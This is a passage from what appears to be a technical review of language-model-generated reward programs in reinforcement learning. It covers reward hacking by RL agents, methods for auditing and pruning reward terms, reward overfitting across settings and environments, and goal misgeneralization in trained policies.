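None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the largest, for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, came from four runs that improved and six that tied. With good instructions, the first programs from Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro needed little repair on the key-and-door task but still often failed on KeyCorridor. Better models and prompts seem to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

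### When the alarm is wrong

The hacking alarm goes off when reward is high and success is low, but an agent halfway through learning a task can also trigger it. Suppose a program gives a reward of 0.3 for picking up the key and 0.3 for opening the door. An agent that has learned both steps but has not yet found the goal earns 0.6 with a success rate of zero. The alarm then prompts Haiku to repair a program that is working.

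When Wang and colleagues removed the alarm, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, and success on the 8×8 key-and-door task hardly changed. They conclude that the alarm had caused unnecessary revisions that made the programs worse. The evidence is thin because each figure comes from three runs and results on KeyCorridor vary a lot. In another test with the alarm and the same default settings, five runs averaged 53%.

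The problem is clearer in the running and hopping tasks, which have no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero every time, while the average reward was around 2,000. This set off the alarm in every round, and Haiku responded by removing terms that had been helping.

The researchers replaced the alarm with a check on whether reward was rising or falling during training. This stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve on the first programs. In the hopping task, agents needed more training. They earned an average of 882 when trained without shaping for as many total episodes as the original refinement procedure used, compared with 525 for agents trained with that procedure.

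### Counting exploited programs

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common these failures are across 20 simulated tasks for two robot hands. It examines programs generated by Eureka and by URDP, an earlier system from some of the same researchers. Reward hacking affected 10.4% of Eureka's programs and 4.7% of URDP's. Another 21.2% of Eureka's programs and 12.6% of URDP's gave no useful signal, so both reward and success stayed near zero.

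Programs that taught agents nothing were therefore more than twice as common as programs that agents exploited. These rates describe the programs that the systems generate, including many they later discard. Eureka selects programs by their success score, so it should reject most programs that agents exploit without succeeding, if a better one is available.

In one of the gamed programs, the task was to open a pair of scissors, and the language model included a term for the scissors being open. The agent held them slightly open and collected reward without completing the task. This makes sense if the term gave about as much reward for a small opening as for a large one, or if opening the scissors further risked dropping them. A reader could not spot the problem from the term's name, since it describes what the user asked for. They would have to compare the reward the term gives at each opening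 with the reward for finishing.

A program for lifting a pot failed because its reward was too noisy to learn from. The language model had added a term for the pot's upward speed, which sounds relevant to lifting, but the speed changed too quickly while the hands were touching the pot. The agent did not exploit this term, because it never learned to do anything useful with it.

### Pruning terms by changing their weights

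Yang and colleagues test which terms help by changing the terms' weights and retraining. This is more informative than the correlations that Liu and colleagues' module-based system uses. If raising a term's weight consistently produces more successful agents, we have better reason to think that rewarding the term helps.

The researchers trained agents on about 140 reward programs that Eureka and URDP had generated for 14 tasks. They used 30 sets of weights for each program, which made about 4,200 agents. The rows below, from a printed sample of this data, show the final success scores for several settings. A fourth weight, for rotation, is 0.1 in every row.

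| Weight on holding | Weight on grasping | Weight on position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.207 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.420 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.463 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.382 |

Raising the weight on grasping from 0.15 to 0.50 more than doubled the score. Raising the weight on holding made almost no difference when the weight on grasping was low. An intermediate weight on position scored best. Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

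To combine results across tasks, the system gives similar quantities a common name. For example, the positions of the scissors and the pot both become "object position". A pretrained model then estimates how these quantities affect one another and the success score. The system adjusts the estimates using step-by-step recordings of the agents and keeps only the strongest links. These links form a graph, which the language model receives when it writes a reward for a new task. The prompt includes an instruction to set a term's weight to zero unless the graph contains a path from that term to the score.

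On six tasks that had not contributed to the graph, agents trained on the resulting programs succeeded 85% of the time on average. This was about as good as URDP and better than Eureka on some tasks, although both of those systems revised their programs in response to results. The new system wrote all 16 of its programs for each task before training any agents on them.

When the language model worked out a graph itself from the task description and the list of available variables, average success fell to 9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the training data, not from asking the model to think about causes. Asking a language model which terms of a reward sound relevant may likewise be an unreliable way to audit it.

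The method's graph describes quantities, not the formulas that use them, so it could support including a term like Eureka's spin penalty without revealing that the formula is faulty. Building the graph also takes 4,200 training runs, as many as about 52 Eureka searches of 80 programs each, so the method saves computing time only if people reuse the graph on many tasks.

### A test on recordings from a real robot

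Yang and colleagues also tested whether the programs' rewards distinguished success from failure on a physical robot. People operated the robot remotely in attempts to pick up a cube, lift a pot and open scissors. For each task, the researchers recorded 25 successes and 25 failures, giving 625 success-failure pairs. They measured the share of pairs in which a program gave the success a higher average reward per step. This share is the AUC, and guessing would give 50%.

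| Task | Written without guidance | Pruned with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 62.5% | 99.6% |
| Lift a pot | 47.9% | 95.3% |
| Open scissors | 51.3% | 94.5% |
| Average | 53.9% | 96.5% |

The unguided programs were barely better than guessing, but they were first attempts, not the programs Eureka would have selected after several rounds of training. The researchers did not train a robot on either set of rewards, so the test measures how well the programs rank recordings, not what an agent would learn from the rewards.

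The failures were ordinary mistakes by people who were not trying to earn reward, so the test may miss programs that are vulnerable to reward hacking. If nobody held the scissors slightly open for a long time, a program that gives too much reward for doing so could still get a perfect score. A harder test would include recordings of agents that had exploited other programs.

The researchers are evaluating their own method. They describe the new system's rewards as consistently aligned with success, but they report failure rates only for Eureka and URDP. Reporting the new system's failure rate too would show how much pruning reduces gaming.

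### Changing the reward as the agent improves

A term may help an untrained agent but hinder it later. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, propose testing for this with fork verification. They pause training and make one copy of the agent for each candidate reward. Each copy continues training briefly on its own reward, then they compare all the copies using the same success score. Because the copies start with the same skills, a difference between them is more likely to come from the rewards. They repeat the comparison and trust the result only if the same reward usually wins by a clear margin.

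The main experiment, on a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet, compared three human-designed rewards, including a dense one for early learning and a later one closer to the actual task. At the first checkpoint, 500, none of the comparisons was reliable. At 1,000, the same reward won every time in the longer trials. At 1,500, one reward did best in short trials and another in the longest. A system that judges a reward from a weak agent or a brief trial may therefore discard one that would be better later.

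Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the length of their trial runs on KeyCorridor. Refinement led to an average success rate of 40% with trials of 500 episodes and 100% with trials of 800. Each average comes from only three runs.

Wu and colleagues then trained eight agents on the dense reward for 50 epochs before switching them to the task reward, and compared them with eight agents that used the task reward from the start.

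| Training | Average peak score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Dense reward for 50 epochs, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward for 100 epochs, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The 50-epoch warm-up gave a higher peak in five of the eight paired runs and a lower peak in the other three. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.305), and extra training explains part of it. When the researchers gave agents without a warm-up as much extra training as fork verification requires, their average peak rose to 0.339. Their final score stayed at 0.019, so the warm-up may help agents keep a skill more than it helps them learn it.

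Other results in the same paper make the size of the benefit uncertain. In a separate comparison of ways to change rewards, eight agents that made the same kind of switch at epoch 50 reached an average peak of 0.185, lower than the peak for agents trained on the task reward throughout. The agents that switched still had a higher average final score, at 0.120.

The researchers also tested two sets of rewards written by language models. In a set with minimal filtering, the 50-epoch warm-up raised the average peak from 0.211 to 0.639 over eight runs. In a set that people had lightly curated, it raised the average peak only from 0.145 to 0.207. In the three runs used to choose a training schedule for the curated set, training worked best without a warm-up.

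All of these gains come from the cabinet task. Every method reached the maximum score on a ball-balancing task and failed on a cube-stacking task. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether changing the reward helps before adopting the change. Fork verification also becomes less reliable with more candidates. On the cabinet task, it identified the best of three or five rewards every time but the best of ten only half the time.

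Removing a dense term stops the program from rewarding the behaviour that the term encouraged, but the agent may still have the habit. This may be noticeable only in conditions where the habit no longer helps.

### Exploits that a success score misses

Generated reward programs sometimes turn useful steps into proxy goals by rewarding them too heavily. Examples include moving forward, opening scissors and holding a key. One in ten of Eureka's generated programs has this problem, which is too many to train on a first draft without checking the result.

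In the circling and scissors examples, the check was easy because reward was high and success was low. All three studies depend on a separate success score. Wang and colleagues use it to trigger warnings, Yang and colleagues to decide which terms matter, and Wu and colleagues to compare copies of an agent. If the score counts the wrong behaviour as success, these methods can favour the program that produced it.

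*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and gently push it to a target. The success score measured only whether the package arrived. Eureka produced a policy that threw the package to the target, which counted as a success. An alarm for high reward and low success would not have gone off, and a search based on the score would have had no basis for rejecting the program. Someone reading the code could still have noticed the problem by checking whether any term required the humanoid to stay in contact with the package.

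Their own system divides the instruction into steps. GPT-5 watches videos of each trained policy, scores how well it carries out each step, and describes what went wrong. The system uses the scores to select a program and the descriptions to revise it. On four humanoid tasks, the resulting policies followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, policies from both systems followed the instructions well, so a plain success score may be enough when there are few ways to reach the goal.

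Another AI model, GPT-4.1, rated how closely the policies followed the instructions, scoring each of five videos per policy four times. The comparison is small because Lee and colleagues trained three policies per task. Both models could also miss a fault that is hard to see on video, as the Gran Turismo experiments suggest.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests searching for counterexamples and testing rewards against a reference measure in cases held back from reward design. For the package task, a counterexample could be a recording of a humanoid throwing the package to the target. A reward program that scores this above a slow, careful push is wrong, whatever its success rate. A person still has to decide that throwing is unacceptable and include the example.

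## Whether a reward program holds in a new environment

A reward program that passes every check has usually been tested only in the simulator where it was designed. Whether it holds in a new environment matters when the program is still in use there. An engineer may reuse it to train a policy further, perhaps on a new robot or a heavier object, or a planner may use it to choose actions while the robot moves. A trained policy normally acts without its reward program, so a policy that carries a wrong goal into new conditions is a separate problem.

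Language to Rewards works in this second way. A wrong term affects the robot's next movements, with no training run in which someone might notice the fault first. Corrections take effect just as quickly, whereas a Text2Reward user has to retrain the policy before its behaviour changes. A person watching a live planner can catch a bad term within seconds, but the robot may do damage in that time.

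### Rewards tuned to one setting

Knox and colleagues found that driving researchers tuned their rewards by trial and error, but knew of no research on the consequences. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied those consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They call a reward overfitted if it beats some alternative in the setting where people tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of settings. A setting is the learning algorithm, its parameters and the environment.

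Their test task is the grid world with food and water that Muslimani and colleagues later used. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The agent's true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, which leaves little room for shaping.

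Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such functions, leaving out those that obviously favour staying at the water. They trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning and ranked the functions by the agents' true score over all of training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. They compared learning algorithms using 107 expert-written functions. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

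| What changed | Functions compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it avoided hunger on about 24% of steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but on only about 3% with 0.99. Another function worked well with DDQN but almost never worked with A2C. The gap between the algorithms shrank when the researchers repeated the comparison with 30 new agents, as expected after picking an extreme case, but it remained large.

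These correlations do not show that the functions specify different tasks under different algorithms. The score covers the whole of training, so a function ranks low if the agent learns the right behaviour from it slowly. The discount factor, however, helps determine which policy is optimal, so a reward without it is an incomplete specification. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving publications and found that only one fully reported the reward, the discount factor, the time step and the rules for ending an episode.

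Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its parameters. The researchers checked whether the optimal policy for each submitted function scored as well as the optimal policy for the sparse reward. Of the 30 functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

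One participant's reward function can fail simply because the food is too far from the water. It gives −0.05 when the agent is both hungry and thirsty, 1 when it is neither, and 0.5 otherwise. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns roughly 0.45 per step, ignoring discounting. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food is 3 to 9 steps from the water. Going back and forth to eat earns about 0.62 per step at a distance of 3, but only about 0.39 at a distance of 9, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the longer trip. At that distance, the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

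Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward functions to an algorithm. They used a lenient criterion, counting anyone who had discarded a function that beat their final choice by 20,000 steps without hunger out of a million under at least one of three standard algorithms. The drop from 25 valid functions to 14 is stronger evidence about new environments, because it concerns optimal policies and does not depend on how well any algorithm learns.

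### Search on a larger scale

The participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions each. A Eureka search tries up to 80, all with one fixed algorithm. Choosing among more candidates in a single setting makes it more likely that the chosen one did best because of something specific to that setting.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 such methods into one framework and compares six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Most searches train 40 policies. The researchers chose a modest learner for the tabletop tasks because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. How much the reward matters therefore depends on the learner. All methods used the same learner on a given benchmark, so the comparison does not show whether a program found with one learner would work with another.

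Most programs in the study are weighted sums, and later rounds of the search mainly adjust the weights. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best program and the reward that comes with the environment, after removing any potential-based shaping. This distance is 0 when two rewards have the same optimal policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated.

On ten tabletop tasks, programs from four methods started at a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward and ended, on average, slightly farther away. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. It had almost no correlation with the trained policies' scores. So search produced better policies without bringing the programs closer to the benchmark's reward. This could be because later rounds fit the program to the learner, or because quite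 different rewards can specify the task equally well. The measurements cover only states that a competent policy visits, so they don't show how the programs differ in the unfamiliar states that a new environment might bring.

### Shaping that depends on the dynamics

A harmless shaping term can become harmful when the environment's dynamics (how it responds to actions) change. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) analyses this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Demonstrations are not enough to distinguish the true reward from the same reward with potential-based shaping added.

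The trouble starts when the shaping term depends on the action instead of the state that follows it. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to in the original environment, the term is

γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

In that environment, the shaping term equals ordinary potential-based shaping. If the same action leads to a different state in a new environment, the term still uses the potential of the old destination, so the sum of the shaping terms no longer telescopes.

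Suppose a wheeled robot is 5 metres along a 10-metre corridor. Reaching the end earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The potential is 0.1 for each metre travelled, and zero at the end. On a dry floor, a forward command moves the robot one metre. With γ = 0.95, the command earns a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.07, whether the program calculates this from the command or from the robot's actual position.

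Suppose the floor ahead is slippery, and the wheels spin without moving the robot. A program that uses the command still gives 0.07 per step, which adds up to 0.07 ÷ 0.05 = 1.4 if the robot spins its wheels forever. A program that uses the actual position gives 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.025 per step, or −0.5 in total. The robot could instead detour over dry floor and reach the end on the 13th step, which is worth 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. Shaping subtracts 0.5 from this under both programs.

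| Behaviour | Shaping uses the command | Shaping uses the actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Spin the wheels forever | 1.40 | −0.50 |
| Take the detour | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The two programs give the same reward for everything the robot does on the dry floor, so no test there could tell them apart. Someone reading the code could find the difference by checking whether the term uses the commanded or the measured motion.

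Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward is safe under all dynamics only if it depends on the current state alone, which is stricter than necessary. By the shaping theorem, a potential-based term calculated from the actual next state is also safe, as the right-hand column shows. The rule would also exclude energy penalties, which depend on actions because people care about how much energy the robot uses. Such a penalty keeps its meaning in a new environment, although its weight may need to change if the robot has to push harder to do the same job.

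Their other result is more useful in practice. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state. If a learned reward also depends only on the state and gives the right optimal policy in one environment, it will do so under any dynamics, provided the original environment meets a technical condition. Their method therefore learns a state-only reward and a separate shaping term together, so that the shaping term can absorb whatever is specific to the training environment. In their transfer tests, agents trained on the state-only reward in environments with very different dynamics behaved optimally or nearly so, while methods that did not account for changes in dynamics failed.

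### From simulation to a real robot

Moving from a simulator to a real robot changes the dynamics in ways nobody can list completely. The reward can also permit behaviour in simulation that would be unacceptable in the real world. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one policy that learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

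DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka, addresses both problems. According to the same study, the prompt for the reward search includes a safety instruction to produce stable, smooth motion. After the search, the system varies physical quantities in the simulator, such as friction, to find the range of each over which the trained policy still succeeds. The language model then chooses ranges within these limits, and the system trains new policies while varying the physics at random. People then compare the resulting policies on the real robot.

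Unlike the safety instruction, the random physics affects the policy rather than the reward program. Training on many levels of friction should help a policy cope with a real floor, but it does not fix a faulty reward term. In the corridor example, a program that rewards commands would reward spinning wheels at every level of friction where they slip. The range test might even hide the fault, because if the first policy fails on slippery floors due to its reward, the system will leave those floors out of the later training. The comparison on the real robot is then the first chance to notice the fault, and only if the test floor is slippery.

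### Formulas and networks outside their range

A reward program calculates its output the same way in a new environment as in the old one, so a reader can work out what it will do there, but the result may still be absurd. Eureka's exponential reward for opening a cabinet would be about 6 million for a drawer that opened twice as far as success requires. The 10-centimetre limit in its fingertip term would need changing for a larger object. The Humanoid program that refers to observations by number would use the wrong ones if the new environment listed them in a different order.

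Someone who compares the code with the new environment can see each of these faults. A missing term is harder to notice. For example, a program with terms only for grass and dirt gives no penalty for driving over lava, and nothing in the code shows that a term is missing.

A learned reward has the opposite weakness, because it gives lava a value that no one taught it. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a reward learned from demonstrations of packing a paintbrush, which may assign an arbitrary value to modelling clay even though both are art supplies. A learned reward can also pick up the wrong rule before the environment changes. If people demonstrate keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop, it may learn to avoid laptops, when they meant to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage.

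The contrast is less sharp when a program gets its inputs from a learned perception system. The formula may give 1 for a target square, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, which anyone can read. But an image classifier that has only those three labels must assign one of them to lava, and if it assigns "target", the formula will reward driving into lava. In a simulator, the variables come straight from the physics engine, but on a real robot they often come from cameras, so checking the reward also requires checking the perception system.

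### A written reward as evidence

The lava example comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than take it literally. The designer chose the function because it led to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind, so it is only weak evidence about anything they did not consider.

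They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain that the robot crosses. If w is a possible set of intended weights, the probability that the designer would write the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average total of each feature when the robot follows the written reward in the training environment, and w · φ̃ scores that behaviour by the intended weights. β represents how reliable the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the intended weights from the written ones.

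If the training environment has no lava, the lava total is zero for every route. The written reward is then equally consistent with every lava weight, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It becomes less uncertain about grass and dirt, because different weights for those would have favoured different routes.

Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each square of dirt subtracts 1. The designer never thought of lava, so the reward program gives it a weight of 0. In a new environment, a short route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a long route crosses seven squares of dirt. For simplicity, assume the robot considers three lava weights equally likely.

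| Intended weight of lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −3 | 3 |
| 0 (as written) | 7 | 3 |
| +10 | 17 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 3 |
| Worst case | −3 | 3 |

A robot that follows the written reward takes the short route. A robot that accounts for uncertainty about that reward but maximizes its average value also takes the short route, because the good and bad possibilities cancel. To be cautious, the robot must also plan for the worst case, which favours the long route.

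Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the new environment and none of the training environment. Their robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. It still did so when the reward was a linear predictor they trained on 1,000 raw observations of the other terrains. Putting a classifier between the observations and the reward, as in the example above, made the task much harder for every method.

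Worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid the unfamiliar squares if they held gold. Its choice of route depends on where each feature's zero point is set, since adding a constant to a feature can change which route has the best worst case. The researchers found that measuring features relative to their training averages worked best, but they expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. The method can't infer a weight for something the features don't capture.

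The approach partly suits generated programs, because a system like Eureka keeps programs that led to high scores in a known simulator. This closely matches the assumption that the designer's reward works well in training. The prompt and the simulator's code also record the information the language model had. But the inference requires working out the best behaviour for many possible rewards, and for a robot hand, each one could mean another training run. The inference also would not reveal a preference that the score leaves out, such as one for a natural gait.

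### Asking the designer or guessing the intent

A robot that acts cautiously can avoid harm without learning what the designer wants. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same kind of uncertainty to choose environments to show the designer. After the designer writes a reward, the system looks for an environment where a revised reward would reduce its uncertainty most. The designer sees the behavior that the current reward produces there and revises the reward.

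The test used a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with a reward that weighted six features such as speed, lane position and distance to other cars. Fourteen robotics experts revised rewards over four rounds. The rewards they wrote for environments the system picked led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than those they wrote for random environments or for crowded ones that looked difficult. Crowded roads were often less informative. In one case the system picked a road with only two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash. It also found near misses that the researchers' rules did not count as violations.

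This could help with the failure in the food-and-water task, where a reward worked in one layout and failed in another. But the system can only propose environments from a set someone has supplied. He and Dragan acknowledge that their method works best when this set covers everything the robot will meet after deployment. If an engineer did not think to include friction in the simulator's settings, the system could not propose a slippery floor.

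Amin and colleagues try to extend a learned reward to new objects without asking a person for more input. They show GPT-4o demonstrations alongside ordinary movements in the same scenes, and it infers what the person was trying to do, such as packing art supplies. When the robot later meets modelling clay, the language model decides whether clay serves that purpose. If it does, the system applies the unchanged reward to the clay as if it were the paintbrush from training, and otherwise it treats the clay as irrelevant.

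The method was better at predicting which of two movements a person would prefer than methods that matched objects by appearance or by the wording of their descriptions. A toothbrush resembles a paintbrush in both name and shape, so matching on either can lead a robot to pack it for an art class. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, the method beat the next best one by 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder tasks. On a real arm, it also gave the highest preference to packing the clay and to storing a phone among other valuables. Like Yang and colleagues' check on recordings from a real robot, these tests score given movements and do not train a new policy.

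The reward in these experiments was a weighted sum of features, so they do not test whether the method can handle the arbitrary outputs of a neural network. The method does not require a learned reward, so a hand-written or generated program over named objects could use the same substitution. The main risk is a wrong guess about intent. For example, if Amin and colleagues' system infers "painting supplies" when the person meant "art supplies", it will leave the clay behind. The system settles on one interpretation and cannot yet decline to act when it is unsure, whereas inverse reward design keeps several interpretations and avoids outcomes on which they differ.

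## Whether a trained policy adopts a shaping term as its goal

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its reward program is correct. Langosco and colleagues first showed this in experiments with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks as policies. None of their rewards contained a shaping term, so their results show how easily proxy goals arise without one.

### Wrong goals from correct rewards

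In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin. Its behaviour fitted the goal "move right", which had earned full reward in every training level.

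The training levels all had different layouts, but this did not prevent the failure because the coin was always at the end. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and raising that percentage reduced the misses further.

An agent can keep pursuing a proxy despite some contradictory evidence, though. In a maze game, agents trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They still relied on the corner when the cheese's position during training varied within a small region near it, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

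In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it was then offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Go to lines" and "go to yellow things" fit the training reward equally well, so the preference for yellow came from the network and the training algorithm.

### Keys without a key bonus

In the keys-and-chests task, the agent hoarded keys it could not use. This task comes closest to the question about shaping terms because a key is a means to the rewarded end. Collecting extra keys lowers the agent's discounted return, so the reward did not encourage it. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state model, by contrast, the agent stays at the instrumental goal because a faulty reward makes staying the best policy.

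Shah and colleagues found a similar effect with shields. Their agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster hits it. Shields protect it from monsters but carry no reward. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, but it went on collecting shields it no longer needed. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on long episodes collected shields at about the same rate as a random agent.

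These experiments cannot show what adding a shaping term would do, because no agent in them received a reward for keys or shields. A key bonus might have strengthened the habit of collecting keys or made no difference.

### A shaping signal inside the algorithm

Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s. In the simplest methods of this kind, the actor becomes more likely to repeat an action when the following sum is positive:

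r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The actor's training signal is the task reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with the critic's estimate as the potential. Suppose the critic has learned that keys lead to chests, and its estimate rises from 5 to 6 when the agent picks up a key. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, picking up the key gives the actor a signal of about 0.99 even though the reward is zero, so the algorithm has in effect created its own key bonus. Proximal policy optimization averages such signals over several steps, but the same principle applies. This may be how the agent came to collect keys without a reward for them.

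An explicit bonus works from the first episode, whereas the critic can assign value to keys only after the agent has opened some chests.

The critic can also be wrong in new conditions, and in a different way from the actor. Across 950 images from CoinRun levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed it would have stopped there, but the agent walked through and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The actor had learned "move right" and the critic something closer to "be at the wall". Testers therefore have to watch what the policy does, because they can't infer its goal from the reward program or the critic.

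### Why a shaping term might become a goal

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the policy to learn skills that carry over to new situations, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Shaping terms can easily meet the second condition. They are also often simple and dense, and the researchers expect both properties to make a policy more likely to adopt a proxy.

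Shaping terms take effect early in training. On the 8×8 key-and-door task, a key bonus influences the policy long before the task reward does. Shaping terms are also easy to compute from what the policy observes. In Eureka, GPT-4 writes them using the code that calculates the observations, so a network needs little computation to track, say, the distance from a hand to a handle.

Automated search also favours shaping terms that correlate with success in training. Eureka keeps the programs whose policies succeed in the simulator, and MLREF gives more weight to terms that rise with the success score. Neither tests whether the correlation holds outside training.

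The weak point in this argument is its assumption that density matters. Langosco and colleagues suggest density as one reason their agent learned to collect keys, but they did not test this. Density also cannot explain why an agent went to the yellow gem, because colour and shape predicted the reward equally often. If networks learn proxies mainly because they are simple, a shaping term may matter only when it rewards something the network would not have learned anyway.

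### Why extra terms might help instead

With a sparse reward, many policies can earn full reward in training but behave differently elsewhere. An extra term can give these policies different rewards in training. In keys-and-chests, for example, a small penalty for each step spent holding a key would make an agent earn more by taking each key straight to a chest than by gathering every key first. An agent trained with this penalty might not develop a habit of hoarding keys.

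A term can do this only if training includes situations where it matters. A penalty for running past the coin would never apply in CoinRun's training levels, where only a wall lies beyond the coin. A potential-based term also leaves every optimal policy optimal, so it cannot make any of them score worse than the others.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, provide some evidence that changing the reward can change the learned goal. They trained an agent in the cheese maze and paused training two-thirds of the way through. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two attempts, and trained a reward network on about 1,800 of these comparisons. The network penalised going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The agent then finished training in the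 original mazes with this network as its reward.

They repeated this with the cheese confined to regions of ten different sizes near the corner. The new reward improved performance in fully random mazes for seven of the ten sizes. It made no difference when the cheese was always in the corner itself, because the penalty then never applied. The network replaced the original reward in these runs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of adding one term. It still shows a reward counteracting a proxy goal.

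Shaping terms may have a second benefit, because testers can read them to see which behaviors to test. The program that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for the key-and-door task rewards picking up the key, opening the door and holding the key. For each of these behaviors, testers could build a room in which it does not help the agent. They could not get the idea of testing for "move right" from CoinRun's reward.

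The list is incomplete because agents have pursued keys and shields that did not appear in their rewards. Language models could suggest further candidates. Before collecting any preferences, Nait El Barj and Sautory showed GPT-4 examples of the agent's behaviour and asked how training might fail to generalize. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location. But other researchers had already published this experiment, so GPT-4 may have known the answer.

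### Dense rewards in new conditions

Several studies compare dense and sparse rewards after a change in conditions, and their results conflict. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained one agent to drive a simulated car using a dense reward for things such as keeping to its lane. They then trained a second agent on a sparse reward for completing the route safely, and gave it the first agent's learned model of how the world responds to actions. The second agent succeeded about 1.23 times as often as the first on unseen lane-following routes, and up to 27 times as often on unseen overtaking routes, so the first agent must have succeeded less than 4% of the time in that last comparison.

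This result fits the idea that the first agent had learned to pursue its dense reward. But the second agent also did better than agents trained from scratch on the sparse reward, so the dense reward had helped through the world model.

*SA-VLA* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for robot policies that take images and instructions as input. When the spatial arrangement changed, policies trained with dense rewards learned faster and more steadily than those trained with sparse ones. The paper's explanation is that feedback at each step kept the policies from overfitting to accidental behaviour during exploration.

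A small racing robot provides evidence for both sides. In *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), penalties for collisions and for driving near the track's edge made the robot keep too far from walls and explore too little. A simpler reward, the square of the throttle setting, worked better in simulation. But the robot zigzagged on the real track because it had learned to exploit flaws in the simulated physics with rapid steering changes. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty for swinging the steering from one extreme to the other.

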